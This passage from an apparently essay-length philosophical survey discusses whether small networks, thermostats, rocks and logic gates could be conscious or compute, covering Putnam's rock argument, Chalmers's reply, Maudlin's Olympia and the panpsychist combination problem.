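| Neural Darwinism | Groups of neurons that bind information by firing together | May explain perception in general |
| Orchestrated objective reduction | Quantum events inside cells | May explain something other than consciousness |
| Integrated information | Integrated causes and effects | Unfolding argument, small networks |
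| Recurrent processing | Loops between neurons | Unfolding argument, small networks |
| Global workspace | Broadcasting information | Small networks |
| Higher-order thought | Representing one's own states | Small networks or other systems |
| Predictive processing | Predicting sensory signals | Small networks or other systems |
| Adaptive resonance | Matching input with expectations | Small networks |
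| Thalamocortical loops | Rhythms linking the thalamus and cortex | Other systems |
| NMDA | A particular kind of synapse | Other systems |
| Attention schema | A model of one's own attention | Other systems |
| Sensorimotor | Knowing how sensations change as one acts | Other systems |
| Self comes to mind | Interaction with a representation of the body | Other systems |

Doerig and colleagues present these as their own interpretations and don't think a theory with a problem should be discarded. But the last two columns show that theories with a simple, clearly defined mechanism tend to count tiny networks as conscious. Theories that avoid this usually do so by describing something complicated that we know from humans, and then it is unclear what else has it.

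Higher-order thought theory illustrates the dilemma. If a higher-order thought is any second stage of processing that represents a first stage, then every two-stage computer program of this kind is conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday sense, such programs no longer qualify, but we need to know what makes a process count as a thought in a mouse or an octopus. Without an answer, the theory may leave out animals that most people think are conscious. Sensorimotor theory has the same difficulty. If a loop between sensing and acting is enough for consciousness, a thermostat is conscious. If consciousness requires the kind of loop humans have, we need to know what is special about it.

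Theories that tie consciousness to parts of the human brain are especially likely to leave out other animals. Doerig and colleagues compare such theories to explaining Microsoft Word by pointing to the hardware and software of one Windows computer. That equipment is enough to run Word, but Word also runs on other machines. Similarly, removing an adult human's thalamus and cortex would make them unconscious, but an animal without a thalamus might have something else that does the same job.

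Doerig and colleagues suggest only that some theories may be unable to avoid both problems at once. They don't rule out a definition that includes mice and excludes two-stage programs. They are right that we have no clear cases of conscious or unconscious small networks against which to test a theory that counts them as conscious, but theories that exclude them have the same problem, since no experiment has shown that the seven-neuron network feels nothing.

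### Adding what the toys lack

Michel and Lau replied that higher-order theories can avoid both problems. On Rosenthal's version, the higher-order state has to use concepts, and they doubt that a network of a few nodes can have any. On their own version, the monitoring mechanism has to distinguish activity the brain generates itself from activity the world causes, and separate meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it has to pass the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. The machine with the camera fails because its records don't go to anything that reasons.

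Michel and Lau say that anything with such a mechanism would in principle be conscious. But they suspect that few materials could do the job in real time, and nobody could build the mechanism out of Swiss cheese, for example. An efficient system might have to resemble a nervous system so closely that it would be more or less biological. Rosenthal (2020), in *Assessing criteria for theories*, also objected to the project, to three of the four criteria, and to how Doerig and colleagues treated his theory.

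Computer scientists Blum and Blum likewise add to the basic idea of a workspace. In their Conscious Turing Machine, an enormous number of processors compete to put information into a short-term memory, which broadcasts the winner to all of them. They define the machine's conscious awareness as the processors' reception of this broadcast, but acknowledge that a definition doesn't prove the machine is conscious in the ordinary sense. They think its feeling of consciousness would come from the workspace together with constant prediction and learning, a rich inner language, and processors for inner speech and for modelling the world. They believe that all properly organised computing systems are conscious, whether made of flesh or silicon. Neither a thermostat nor a workspace of a few neurons is organised this way.

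These additions exclude the toy systems, but they also raise doubts about how much the original mechanism matters. The camera machine has a monitor but lacks general reasoning, so consciousness might depend on the reasoning rather than the monitoring. Doerig and colleagues warn that an extra ingredient may turn out to matter more than the mechanism it was meant to support.

Masking experiments can't show whether broadcasting or monitoring would be enough for consciousness in a creature that can't reason. Participants are able to reason on every trial, whether or not they see the arrow. The trials differ in whether the arrow gets into the workspace, or whether the person represents themselves as seeing it. The results are therefore evidence that broadcasting or monitoring makes the difference in creatures that can already reason. To exclude the camera machine, a theorist has to rely on the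 ability to reason, which the experiments kept constant.

Michel and Lau require general reasoning because they think monitoring serves to guide what the rest of the mind believes, so a monitor with no beliefs to guide isn't performing its function. The requirement is therefore part of their theory and not just a way of excluding awkward cases. But it raises the question of how much reasoning is enough. A mouse that stops at a shadow and then carries on may be forming a simple belief about whether the shadow was a threat. If that is enough, a fairly small program might also qualify, but a stricter requirement might exclude the mouse.

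### From neurons to electrons

In *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism* (2020), Michael St Jules argued that the problem extends well beyond small networks, because the mechanisms these theories require can be found almost everywhere once we describe them in purely physical terms. An electron affects its neighbours, which affect it in return, so it takes part in a kind of recurrent processing. Broadcasting is global only in relation to some system, and in a small enough system any signal goes everywhere. If one thing causes another, the effect carries some information about the cause, so it might count as a very poor higher-order representation. St Jules concluded that these theories can't exclude panpsychism without drawing arbitrary lines. This made him think panpsychism more likely, though he didn't conclude that it is true.

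St Jules also argued that the difference between loops and chains is less fundamental than it seems. Suppose neuron A makes B fire, which makes A fire again. If we treat A now and A a moment later as separate items, the loop becomes a chain of three. This describes the sequence of events accurately but leaves out a physical difference. Weakening a connection in a loop affects every later round, whereas weakening a link in a chain of separate neurons changes only one step. St Jules recognised that someone could require the same neuron to take part again, but he found it implausible that this matters.

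A theorist might try to avoid attributing consciousness to simple systems by requiring several processes in a particular arrangement, for example senses that feed into attention, working memory and a model of the self. St Jules thinks this is more promising, but he expects that such an arrangement would appear throughout nature unless it were extremely complicated. He also expects that we could never justify a minimum number of neurons for each part, and he worries that we would end up with a theory of human brains instead of consciousness.

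In October 2022, St Jules added a note withdrawing some of this because he thinks he stretched some of the theories too far. He now thinks global workspace theory is better understood as describing what accompanies consciousness in human brains than as explaining what makes anything conscious, though he counts this against the theory. He also says he may have misinterpreted most of the higher-order theories.

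St Jules discussed the argument with Tomasik, who raised the possibility that a whole could be conscious even if its parts were not. Tomasik gave the example of a table made by resting a flat piece of wood on four others. Many people would say that the table differs in kind from a single piece of wood. But you can also put things on a single piece of wood and eat from it, so it has some properties of a table. St Jules mostly agreed that wholes can differ from their parts, but saw no good place to draw a line between conscious and unconscious systems.

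His argument is strongest against theories with a very simple mechanism, such as recurrence, and much weaker against theories that require several different processes to work together. An electron has a higher-order representation only if every effect counts as representing its cause, and higher-order theorists don't have to accept that. A concept can also have unclear boundaries without applying to everything a little, as Muehlhauser said about furniture. A workspace theorist may not be able to say whether a workspace needs five specialised processes or five hundred, but an electron has none, so it has nothing to broadcast to.

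## Whether every physical object computes

Anyone who thinks that performing the right computation is enough for a mind needs to explain why rocks don't perform it. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any rock already does, whichever computation it is.

### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Before replying to Putnam's argument, Chalmers goes through it using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because the radiation it receives from its surroundings keeps changing. So we can divide the seven minutes into seven stretches and call the sets of conditions the rock passes through in each s₁ to s₇. No two sets overlap.

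A machine that alternates between two states, A and B, goes through ABABABA in seven steps. Putnam matches A with the rock being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B with the rock being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

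The rock has now gone through the machine's states in the right order. The same method works for any other machine. For a longer program, we would cut the seven minutes into more pieces and match each piece to one of the program's states.

John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He suggested that under the right interpretation, his wall is running WordStar, an early word processor. He inferred that a thing computes only relative to someone who interprets it, and that computation isn't part of its physics.

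Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is only a list of conditions with nothing in common, not a genuine state of the rock. He doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and the objection would need one if it is an objective matter which things have minds.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to follow the machine's rule. "A leads to B" has to mean that the system would go from A to B however it came to be in A. If someone had opened a window at 12:03, the draught might have put the rock into a condition that has no label. Putnam tried to prove that each condition of the rock determines the next, but his proof also uses the influences that reach the rock during the next minute, so it does not show that the rock's condition alone determines what follows.

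A machine's rule also covers states that don't come up on a particular run. Suppose our machine has a third state, C, which leads to A. C never occurs in ABABABA, so Putnam's labels don't specify which condition of the rock would count as C, and we have no reason to think that A would follow it. Putnam has matched the rock to the record of one run, not to the machine. Similarly, a recording of a phone call contains the right answers to the caller's questions, but it would play the same answers if the questions were different.

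Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's argument. The object needs a clock, which is any part that goes through a fixed series of states regardless of what happens around it. It also needs a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Neither is rare, since radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial. We can then label every combination of clock state and dial position.

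| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial in position 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial in position 2 | C | A | B | A |

In every row, A leads to B, and both B and C lead to A. If the dial is in position 1, C never occurs. But if someone had started the clock with the dial in position 2, C would have occurred and A would have followed, so the rule that C leads to A holds even when C is unused. The clock must never run out of new states, or the last column would have nothing to lead to. Every object with such a clock and a dial therefore implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

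Chalmers accepts this result, but he thinks it shows only that such automata are the wrong tool for describing minds. From any given state, an automaton of this kind can follow only one path, which ends in a cycle. He compares it to a wind-up toy. A person's mind, by contrast, would have taken a different course if the world had been different.

### Machines with inputs

When a machine takes inputs, each state can lead to several others, depending on the input. Putnam agreed that a rock can't implement every machine of this kind, because it doesn't have the right inputs and outputs. But he claimed that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every machine with the same inputs and outputs. If so, what goes on inside the system makes no difference, and functionalism implies behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

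A clock won't help here, because its state doesn't depend on the inputs. Chalmers instead uses an input memory, which ends up in a different state for every possible series of inputs. A strip of paper that gets a new mark for each input would work.

Suppose a machine has two states, EVEN and ODD. It starts in EVEN and switches whenever it receives a 1, so its state shows whether the number of 1s so far is even. A strip of paper records the same inputs as they arrive, so it reads 1, then 10, then 101. If we label every strip that has an even number of 1s EVEN and every other strip ODD, the labelled strips follow the machine's rule for all inputs, including those that nobody has given. But the paper contains only the marks, and we did the counting when we chose the labels.

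Chalmers gives a more striking example with two devices. The first always outputs 0. The second receives a number, laboriously works out whether it is prime, and outputs 0 either way. Because their outputs are the same, the first device implements the prime tester once it is given a dial and an input memory. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this type. It would follow that two people who would always behave alike had the same mind, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs.

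### States made of parts

Chalmers attributes the problem to these automata having states with no internal structure. The state of a brain consists of the states of billions of neurons, and what each neuron does next depends on others. He therefore uses combinatorial-state automata, where a state is a list of values, one for each part, such as [1, 0, 1], and a rule determines each part's next value from the current values of all the parts. A physical system implements one only if it has a separate region for each part and the rule holds for every combination of values.

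The two units that copy each other show why this blocks the trick. Suppose we try to fake them with two strips of paper, each of which gains a mark at every step. The left strip's next label should be the right strip's current value, but the left strip contains no trace of the right one. If the right strip had stood for 0 instead of 1, the left strip would have looked the same at the next step but needed a different label.

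Someone trying to fake the computation could make each strip copy everything on all the strips at each step. With three parts, every record then triples in length at each step, and after 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. The fake would soon be larger than the known universe. A fake brain would have far more than three parts and would reach that size within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex automaton does so because its parts really affect one another in the right way. Searle's wall almost certainly lacks that organisation.

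He admits two faults in this account. It still counts the exploding fake as an implementation, even though no such thing could exist, and he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't say exactly what that would involve. The account may also be too strict in requiring a separate region for each part, because computers with virtual memory move the same piece of data from place to place. But some requirement of this kind is necessary, because otherwise we could invent the "parts" by relabelling the states of the whole, and the easy fakes would count as implementations again.

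### What the reply lets in

This defence blocks the conclusion that rocks have minds like ours, but it doesn't rule out that they compute. Chalmers says that "most systems will implement a 2-state CSA" (combinatorial-state automaton). A pebble that can rest in either of two hollows is an example. Wherever it starts, a push to the left puts it in the left hollow and a push to the right puts it in the right one. It stores one bit, as a thermostat's lever does.

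Even the two-unit loop is easy to find outside brains and circuits. If we hang two identical pendulums from a loose horizontal string and set one swinging, its motion dies away as the other's builds up, and then the motion passes back. If we look once per exchange, each pendulum is doing what the other was doing the last time we looked. When both hang still, they stay still. If we ignore friction, the pendulums follow every line of the table for two units that copy each other, and each pendulum has its own region of space.

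Chalmers's account seems to imply that if a trivial computation were enough for experience, experience would be nearly everywhere. He doesn't draw this conclusion in his reply to Putnam, which is about computations complex enough for a mind. His account excludes false implementations by requiring a great deal of structure, but a two-state automaton requires hardly any. A theorist who thinks two states are enough for experience therefore can't use his account to attribute experience to thermostats but not to pebbles.

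This result is much milder than Putnam's, which gives a rock your mind and everyone else's. Here, the pebble has only whatever experience goes with two states. A large rock might still contain a great many subjects, since Chalmers expects a computer that runs two sufficiently complex programs at once to have two minds. Tomasik can welcome this, because he already counts every physical process as a computation. Others may require a more complex computation, but that would probably rule out experience in the thermostat as well as the pebble.

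### The same gate as AND and OR

Even when engineers build an object to compute, as with a logic gate, the function it computes depends on a convention. The gate below outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
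| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high is an AND gate if high means 1, but an OR gate if low means 1. Engineers have used both conventions. Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, gives the examples of a common family of chips, in which 0 volts means false and 5 volts means true, and the RS-232 standard, in which −15 to −3 volts means true and 3 to 15 volts means false. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* also discusses a system that counts as AND or OR depending on who uses its output, though its physical behavior is the same.

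If AND gates had one kind of experience and OR gates another, this gate's experience would depend on what its users had agreed to call 1. Someone who thinks experience is a fact about the gate can avoid this by tying experience to what the two readings share. Under both readings, one combination of inputs gives one output and the remaining three give the opposite output. In an XOR gate, two combinations give each output, so it differs from an AND gate under either convention.

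This solution works when the conventions only swap names. Philosophers also discuss devices with three voltage levels. Suppose one's output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. The device is an AND gate if we count low and medium as 0, and an OR gate if we count medium and high as 1. Both groupings follow real physical differences. We could keep all three levels separate, but a more sensitive instrument would reveal further differences within each. So before we can say which experience goes with a gate's computation, we need to know how finely to divide its states.

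### A happy cup of tea

Chalmers rejected Putnam's rock because it matches only one run of a machine. Bishop argues that, where experience is concerned, one run is enough.

Suppose a robot feels happy for a minute purely because of the program it runs. We record its inputs, return it to its starting state and give it the same inputs again. It goes through the same states, so it should be happy again. But this time we know the inputs in advance. If the program has an instruction such as "if the input is above 0, go to B, otherwise go to C", we already know that the robot will go to B. The program reduces to a fixed series of states, and Putnam's method can match a fixed series to the states of a cup of tea as it cools. If passing through that series makes the robot happy, the tea is happy too, and, as Bishop puts it, "little pixies are dancing everywhere". He finds this absurd and concludes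 that running a program is not enough to make a robot conscious.

The obvious objection is that the tea would not have responded correctly to other inputs. Bishop answers with a series of robots that all look at a bright red square. In each robot, engineers replace one more branching instruction with the single step that the known input will trigger. If the last robot experiences nothing, then the experience of red must fade or suddenly vanish along the way, even though the engineers have removed only instructions that were never going to run. Bishop concludes that what a robot would have done given other inputs can't matter to what it experiences now. Recognising words may well require an ability to handle other words, but he sees no similar requirement in the idea of feeling happy.

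The robot example strongly supports the claim that unused instructions don't matter, but extending the argument from the last robot to the tea takes a further step. In the last robot, each state of the circuits still causes the next, through many components that act on one another. The tea cools because of the air around it, and would have gone through other states in a colder room. Bishop says that the tea's states can be predicted from its starting condition and its surroundings, but this relies on the same knowledge of later surroundings that Chalmers refused to allow Putnam. So someone could agree that the last robot is happy and still deny that the tea is, by requiring the parts to affect one another in the right way during the run itself.

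Panpsychists also have no reason to welcome the conclusion that the tea is happy. Putnam's way of labelling the tea's physical states would fit a program for misery just as well, so the tea would be happy and miserable at the same time, and in every other mental state that a program can produce.

### Machinery that never moves

Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) had already raised the same doubt with a more elaborate machine. He begins with an ordinary computer, Klara, running a program that is supposed to be enough for an experience such as a toothache. Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, each of which is full for one value of a bit and empty for the other.

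He then describes a simpler machine, Olympia. Its troughs stand in the order in which Klara would visit them on one particular run. If Klara would return to a trough, a pipe connects it to a second one further along, so that both always have the same contents. A mechanical arm travels down the row and fills or empties each trough exactly as Klara would. The arm's movements don't depend on what is in the troughs, so it makes the right changes on this run without computing anything of interest.

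Maudlin supplies what is missing by putting a copy of Klara at each trough and jamming its gears with a block of wood, which is chained to a float in the water. If the trough had unexpected contents, the float would move and pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm. Olympia would then respond correctly to any data. She is therefore running Klara's program, and if the program is enough for a toothache, she has one. But on this run the troughs contain what they should, so no float moves and every copy of Klara stays jammed.

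If the chains rust until any pull would snap them, Olympia can no longer respond correctly to other data. She has therefore stopped running the program, and on the computational view she may have lost her toothache. Yet the arm moves as before and the chains still hang motionless. Maudlin asks how the rest of the system could "know" that the chains had weakened. He compares them to pins in a pinball machine that are nowhere near the ball's path. Removing those pins doesn't change the ball's path or the reasons it follows that path, although it would have changed the path of a different shot.

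The same applies to brains. Suppose all of someone's neurons fire in exactly the same pattern during two different minutes, but between those minutes a surgeon cuts a connection that carries no signal in either. The cut changes what the brain would have done under other conditions. A computational theorist has to allow that it might also change what the person experienced in the second minute, which Maudlin finds incredible. He thinks that experience at a time depends on physical activity at that time, and concludes that running the right program can't be sufficient for experience. His argument is compatible with a brain made of silicon or water pipes being conscious, if its parts acted on one another as neurons do.

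Others have tried to show that Olympia isn't a fair test. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does, and that the contents of the troughs don't cause the arm's movements. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. If either reply succeeds, Olympia was never carrying out the right computation, so her chains make no difference to whether she has a toothache.

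A bolder reply is that unused possibilities do matter to experience. Chalmers treats them as part of having a computational organisation, though he says that Maudlin's argument needs a fuller answer than he gives. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* cites Fekete and Edelman for the point that anyone who holds this view should explain how a mere possibility can affect what a system feels. Under integrated information theory, such possibilities do affect experience. If experiments supported the theory's prediction about silent neurons, Maudlin's assumption about physical activity would seem much less plausible.

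This dispute matters a great deal for logic gates, because an AND gate uses only one of the four lines in its truth table at a time. When both inputs are 1 it outputs 1, but so would an OR gate or a wire connected to the power supply. Only the three unused lines distinguish it from them. If unused possibilities can't affect experience, then any experience the gate has at that moment can't be due to its being an AND gate.

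### Which labels count

Putnam needs a permissive rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple mapping account. On this account, a system computes if we can label its states so that they follow one another in the right order. Chalmers adds that the states must cause one another and that the system must have the right parts. On the semantic account, the states must also represent something, and Brette doubts that anything in a thermostat represents temperature.

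In a 2015 book, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defended a mechanistic account of computation, in which a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process signals according to a rule. The signals can be voltages, beads or anything else with enough distinguishable states. A logic gate computes on this account. A stomach doesn't, because its function requires actual food, and neither does a rock, because it has no function. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023) criticises Piccinini's account and suggests that the criticisms also apply to other mechanistic accounts.

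The mechanistic account explains well why we use calculators and not rocks to do arithmetic. It is less helpful about experience if functions come from designers or evolution. An accident could produce an exact copy of a manufactured logic gate. Maudlin supposes that an exact copy of his brain would have the same experiences as he does, even if it had just come into existence. By the same reasoning, the accidental gate should have whatever experience the manufactured one has, even though it has no function.

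Piccinini and Neal Anderson propose a different test in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). As they explain in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, a system's physical states must carry the same information about the computation as the states we match them with, "neither more nor less". The strip of paper seems to fail this test. The label EVEN means only that the number of 1s so far is even, whereas the paper shows every input in order, and therefore every state the machine has been in. Anderson and Piccinini conclude that both unlimited and limited pancomputationalism are false, so some systems compute nothing. They also think that consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well as computation. If so, a gate could pass their test for computing and still have no experience.

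*Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out* calls it surprising that this account moves away from the mechanistic framework Piccinini had defended. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) questions whether we need a test at all. Anderson and Piccinini had compared unlimited pancomputationalism to the claim that a block of marble already is every sculpture someone could carve from it. Curtis-Trudel prefers an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which the same pile is both fifty-two cards and one deck. This doesn't make counting pointless, because we choose what to count according to what we want to know. Anderson and Piccinini reply that both counts reflect real ways of dividing up the pile, whereas Putnam's labels reflect nothing about how the rock is organised.

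For a realist such as Vinding, whether a thermostat has an experience can't depend on what anyone wants to know about it. He would still need to know which computational descriptions matter, although scientists may well be free to choose whichever one suits their question.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to find computations that belong to the system itself. In earlier work, they ignored all labels and treated two internal states x and y as one if

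b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible series of inputs w,

where b_x(w) is the output that the system gives if it starts in x and receives w. The thermostat's idle and heating states remain distinct, because at 20 °C they lead to different outputs. But this method can't tell the prime tester from the device that always outputs 0, since every state of either one leads only to 0. Kanai and Ma acknowledge the same difficulty with lookup tables, which can match the behaviour of a far more intricate system. They therefore now also ask how each internal part would respond if someone interfered with another. Interfering with the prime tester halfway through a calculation would change its later steps, and the other device has no calculation to disturb.

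They also require that every state we pick out affect how the system behaves. The two positions of the thermostat's lever meet this condition, but the rock's "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" does not. Kanai and Ma's claim about consciousness is only conditional: if it depends on structure of this sort, any two systems with the same relevant structure share it. They leave open how much structure is enough.

Another approach is a simplicity rule, which accepts a set of labels only if it is much shorter than the run it describes. Two labels cover years of a thermostat's operation, since one lever position means idle and the other means heating. A rock needs a new label at every step, and each has to describe a physical condition in detail, because "whatever the rock is like at 12:02" works only for that one run. To label the rock as a prime tester, we would also have to work out first what the prime tester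 does. The list of labels would then contain the whole computation, and the rock would contribute only a series of different conditions.

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in, and simplicity comes in degrees. This isn't a problem for Tomasik, who already thinks that some interpretations are merely more natural than others. A realist would have to say exactly how short the list must be for an experience to occur, and would have to answer Chalmers's doubt that any objective line separates natural states from unnatural ones.

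| Rule | What it requires of the labels | Rock running ABABABA | Two-state thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | They follow the right order on one run | Computes | Computes |
| Causal | Every transition would hold, whatever the circumstances | Excluded | Computes |
| Mechanistic | They describe signals that the system has the function of processing | Excluded | Unclear, since it needs real heat |
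| Robust mapping | They carry the same information about the computation as the physical states | Excluded | Probably computes |
| Intrinsic | They mark differences that affect what the system does | Excluded | Computes |
| Simplicity | They take far less space to list than the run does | Excluded | Computes |

The entries for the thermostat are inferences from the rules. The thermostat satisfies most of the rules that exclude the rock. It satisfies the simplicity rule most easily, because the simplest machines have the shortest lists of labels. The pebble in its two hollows and the pendulums satisfy that rule just as easily.

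## The combination problem and the panpsychist answers

Panpsychists who think electrons have experiences can attribute experience to a thermostat's parts whether or not the thermostat computes anything. But to attribute an experience to the whole thermostat, or to a person, constitutive panpsychists have to explain how small subjects could add up to a single larger one.

### A hundred feelings

The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He asks us to imagine packing a hundred feelings together as closely as we can. Each remains the same feeling, "shut in its own skin, windowless". If the group had a feeling too, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and "a totally new fact". The other hundred might cause it to appear, but we could never deduce it from them. James also imagines giving twelve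 men one word each of a twelve-word sentence. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however hard each man thinks of his word and however close together they stand.

James believed this because he thought that nothing ever really combines. Water, in his view, is just the old atoms in a new position, and its new properties are the effects that atoms in this position have on our senses and on other substances. Philip Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, points out that this reasoning isn't specific to minds. Most philosophers think that molecules exist whether or not anyone observes them, so they would reject James's reasoning. Yet many of them still feel that combining minds is especially difficult.

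Goff once tried to explain the difference with Lego. If seven bricks are stacked on top of each other, there has to be a tower. But if seven people each see one colour of the spectrum, there doesn't have to be an eighth who sees white. He later accepted that someone could deny the existence of the tower without contradicting themselves. He now thinks the difference is in how well we understand what we are imagining, and he states the argument against combining subjects roughly like this:

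1. For any group of subjects, we can conceive of those subjects existing, with the experiences they have, and no further subject.
2. If we can conceive of something, and we completely understand what we are conceiving of, then it is possible.
3. We completely understand what an experience is when we think of it in terms of how it feels.
4. So any group of subjects could exist without a further subject.
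5. So the experiences of the particles in a brain can't account for the experience of a person, and constitutive panpsychism is false.

The second premise mentions understanding because of cases like water. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water that contains no hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. We can have the ordinary idea of water without knowing what water is. We can also have the ordinary idea of a Lego brick without knowing what plastic is, so we learn little from being able to imagine the bricks without the tower. Pain seems different, because we seem to learn what pain is by feeling it.

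Many physicalists reject the third premise, but panpsychists can't easily do so. Panpsychists often argue against physicalism by conceiving of a zombie, an exact physical copy of a person without any experience, and concluding that experience must be something more than the physical facts. The argument about combining subjects has the same form, but its zombie is made of particles that all have experiences, although the zombie itself has none.

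However, the third premise is weaker for particles than for people, so the argument is less convincing for the particles in a brain than for James's twelve men. We know what it is like to see red because we have seen it, but nobody knows what it is like to be an electron, if it is like anything. Chalmers makes this point about a related argument in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. If we knew what the experiences of particles were like, we might understand how they make up ours.

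### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers thinks there are at least three combination problems: how small subjects could make up a large one, how a few simple qualities could make up all the qualities we experience, and how their arrangement could produce the structure of our experience.

The problem about qualities arises because physics has only a handful of fundamental properties, such as mass and charge. If each has one kind of experience as its inner nature, a handful of basic qualities must somehow produce the smell of coffee, the sound of a cello and everything else we experience. Chalmers calls this the palette problem. The philosopher Luke Roelofs suggests that the qualities we know are blends. Orange looks simple, but we can tell that it has some red and yellow in it because we have seen those colours separately. Red might also be a blend, but of qualities so alien that we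 never experience them on their own. Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, doubts this. She thinks orange may resemble red and yellow because it is close to them in hue, not because it contains them.

A panpsychist could instead suppose that particles already have the full range of qualities. But then either most of those qualities would have no physical effects, or the underlying physics would have to be far more complicated than it appears.

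The problem about structure is that if experience is the inner nature of brain activity, we would expect the two to have the same structure, but they don't seem to. When someone looks at a chessboard, their experience contains a flat grid of 64 squares. The brain activity behind it consists of electrical and chemical changes in cells spread through folded tissue. The brain does contain maps of the visual field, but Chalmers thinks even these are too different from what we see. He considers this one of the more powerful arguments against the kind of panpsychism he finds most attractive.

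His best suggestion is that experience has the structure of the information in the brain, which may well include something like a grid. But physically, this information is just one of many patterns in the brain's matter. It is unclear why the matter's inner nature should follow that pattern rather than the arrangement of the cells.

Goff thinks only the problem about subjects threatens to make panpsychism incoherent, and he regards the problems about qualities and structure as details for panpsychists to work out. He seems to be right about thermostats. If a thermostat has any experience, it is presumably something like Chalmers's bare "flash", with hardly any variety or structure to explain. But explaining how many subjects combine into one is no easier for a thermostat than for a brain.

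### A relation that joins subjects

Goff accepts the argument against combining subjects up to step 4. He objects that this step shows only that subjects don't produce a further subject just by existing. The parts of a car engine don't produce an engine just by existing either, because they also have to be related in the right way. He suggests that a relation between subjects, which he calls phenomenal bonding, makes them form a further subject.

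Goff admits that we don't know what this relation is like, but he thinks we should expect not to know. We can observe a subject only by introspection, and each of us can introspect only one, so we never observe how two subjects are related. We can't learn this from physics either, because physics describes relations such as distance only mathematically. For all we know, phenomenal bonding could be what distance really is.

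Siddharth (2021), in *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, replies that Goff defines the phenomenal bonding relation by what he needs it to do, without showing that anything could do it. Suppose two cubes, each with a volume of 1, touch along one face without overlapping. Someone might claim that a relation called "volume contraction" makes their total volume only 1.5, and that we can't understand this because it is a basic fact about the world. We would reject the claim because geometry rules it out.

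Siddharth thinks the nature of subjects also rules out phenomenal bonding. Subjects don't seem to have smaller subjects as parts, and their experiences seem to be private. If a scientist gave two friends exactly alike experiences of eating an apple, there would still be two experiences, one for each friend.

Gregory Miller suggests that the relation is co-consciousness, which holds between experiences you have together, such as seeing a bird and hearing it chirp. We know this relation from our own experience, and Miller thinks we can extend the idea to separate subjects, much as we extend the idea of one event being earlier than another from the days and months we live through to the history of the universe. Siddharth objects that "earlier than" relates events in both cases, whereas the co-consciousness we know relates a sight to a sound, not two subjects. We could also use Miller's method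 to defend volume contraction. We understand how two overlapping unit cubes can have a total volume of less than 2, but we can't extend this to cubes that only touch.

The comparison with cubes seems too strong, because we are much less certain that experiences are private than that the volumes of the cubes add up. As far as we know, nobody has felt anyone else's headache, but that may be because nobody's brain has been part of anyone else's, and not because subjects in general can't share experiences. Siddharth is right, though, that Goff gives no positive reason to think subjects can combine, apart from the attractions of panpsychism.

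Phenomenal bonding also makes it less clear why we should attribute experience to particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* raises the worry that if an unknown relation can turn conscious particles into a conscious person, it might also turn unconscious particles into one. Goff can reply that particles still need an inner nature, and that experience is the only one we know. But then the case for panpsychism depends on that argument rather than on the claim that only experience could explain experience.

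Chalmers asks how far phenomenal bonding would spread. Suppose that if A is bonded to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same subject. If the bonding relation is distance, there would then be a single subject the size of the universe, since every particle is at some distance from every other. If bonding doesn't spread like this, there may be a separate subject for each bonded pair, and it is hard to see how a subject the size of a brain could arise. A panpsychist needs a relation that joins the particles in a brain to each other but not to everything else, and no fundamental relation in physics seems to do this.

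### Qualities without small subjects

Goff argues that we can't see how subjects could combine. Sam Coleman goes further in *The Real Combination Problem* (2013), arguing that we can see that no relation could make them combine. Philosophers still disagree about what the problem is. Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, find two competing interpretations of it in the literature.

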